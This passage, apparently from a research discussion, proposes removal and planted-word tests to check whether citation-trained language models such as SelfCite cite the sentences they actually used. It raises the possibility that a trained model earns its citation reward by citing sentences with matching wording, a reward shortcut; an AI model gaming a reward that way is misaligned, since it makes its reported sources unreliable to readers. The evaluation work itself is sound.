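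The obvious next experiment would be a removal test before and after training, with a limit on the number of cited sentences. Without that limit, the trained model would look better even if it chose its sources no more faithfully, because SelfCite's average citation grew from 84 to 106 tokens and deleting more text usually does more damage. But length doesn't explain the whole improvement in support. When Chuang and colleagues limited the selected citations to about their original length, F1 on HotpotQA still rose from 64.1 to 66.4.

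The planting test would be a stronger check because none of these rewards involves planted words. Khan and Bhuyan have already used it to show that rewards for correct answers leave citations largely unchanged, and one of their models was Search-R1, so that result could serve as a baseline for VERITAS. If SelfCite's model has learned to cite what it used, planted words should attract fewer citations than before. But a sentence that shares a statement's wording also tends to make that statement more probable, so the model may instead have learned to cite sentences with matching words, and planted words would then attract as many citations as before or more.
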